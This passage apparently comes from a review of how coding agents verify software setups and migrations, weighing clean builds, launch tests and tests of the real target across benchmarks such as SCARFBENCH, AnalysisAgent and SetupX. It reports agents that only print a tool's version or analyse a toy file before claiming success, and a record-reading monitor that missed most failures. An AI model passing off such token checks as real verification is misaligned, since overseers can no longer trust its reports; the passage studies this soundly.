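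A clean build is a sensible recommendation for now, although these experiments show no measured gain from it. It requires a second build, which may be slow for a large project.

#### Launching the program

A launch test would start the finished artifact with the same command, settings and port its users rely on, then send it a request. In SCARFBENCH, the test could reveal a wrong launch command, a missing component or a wrong port.

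The evidence for adding a launch step is indirect. In SCARFBENCH, agents told to launch their applications got fewer of them to start than agents with guides did, but mostly because their builds had failed. A fair test would add a launch step to the guides and change nothing else. Sending one request to the running application would also not be enough to find a missing page or a wrong answer, so the gain in complete migrations might be small.

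#### Testing the actual target

The judge in AnalysisAgent provides the most direct measurement of how much testing the real requirements helps. It rejects an agent that has only printed the tool's version or analysed a toy file, and it raised the completion rate from 69% to 89%. The self-correction results also support such testing, but they don't separate the effect of the test from that of extra attempts.

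These checks work because something runs and produces evidence. The monitor described earlier, which only read the agent's record, missed most failures.

A partial check can leave it unclear whether a setup works. In one of SetupX's tasks, the agent had to set up the Python library for TerminusDB, a database that runs as a separate server. Qwen Code, another coding agent, started the server and confirmed that the test tool could find 1,499 tests, but it didn't run the tests that connect the library to the server. SetupX ran them, and 122 passed and 5 were skipped. Qwen Code's setup might have passed them too, but its checks were not enough to confirm that.

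Bouzenia and colleagues recommend checking an agent's work against concrete results before a team adopts it. For the notes service, that would mean requesting a PDF and opening it to check that it contains the right note.
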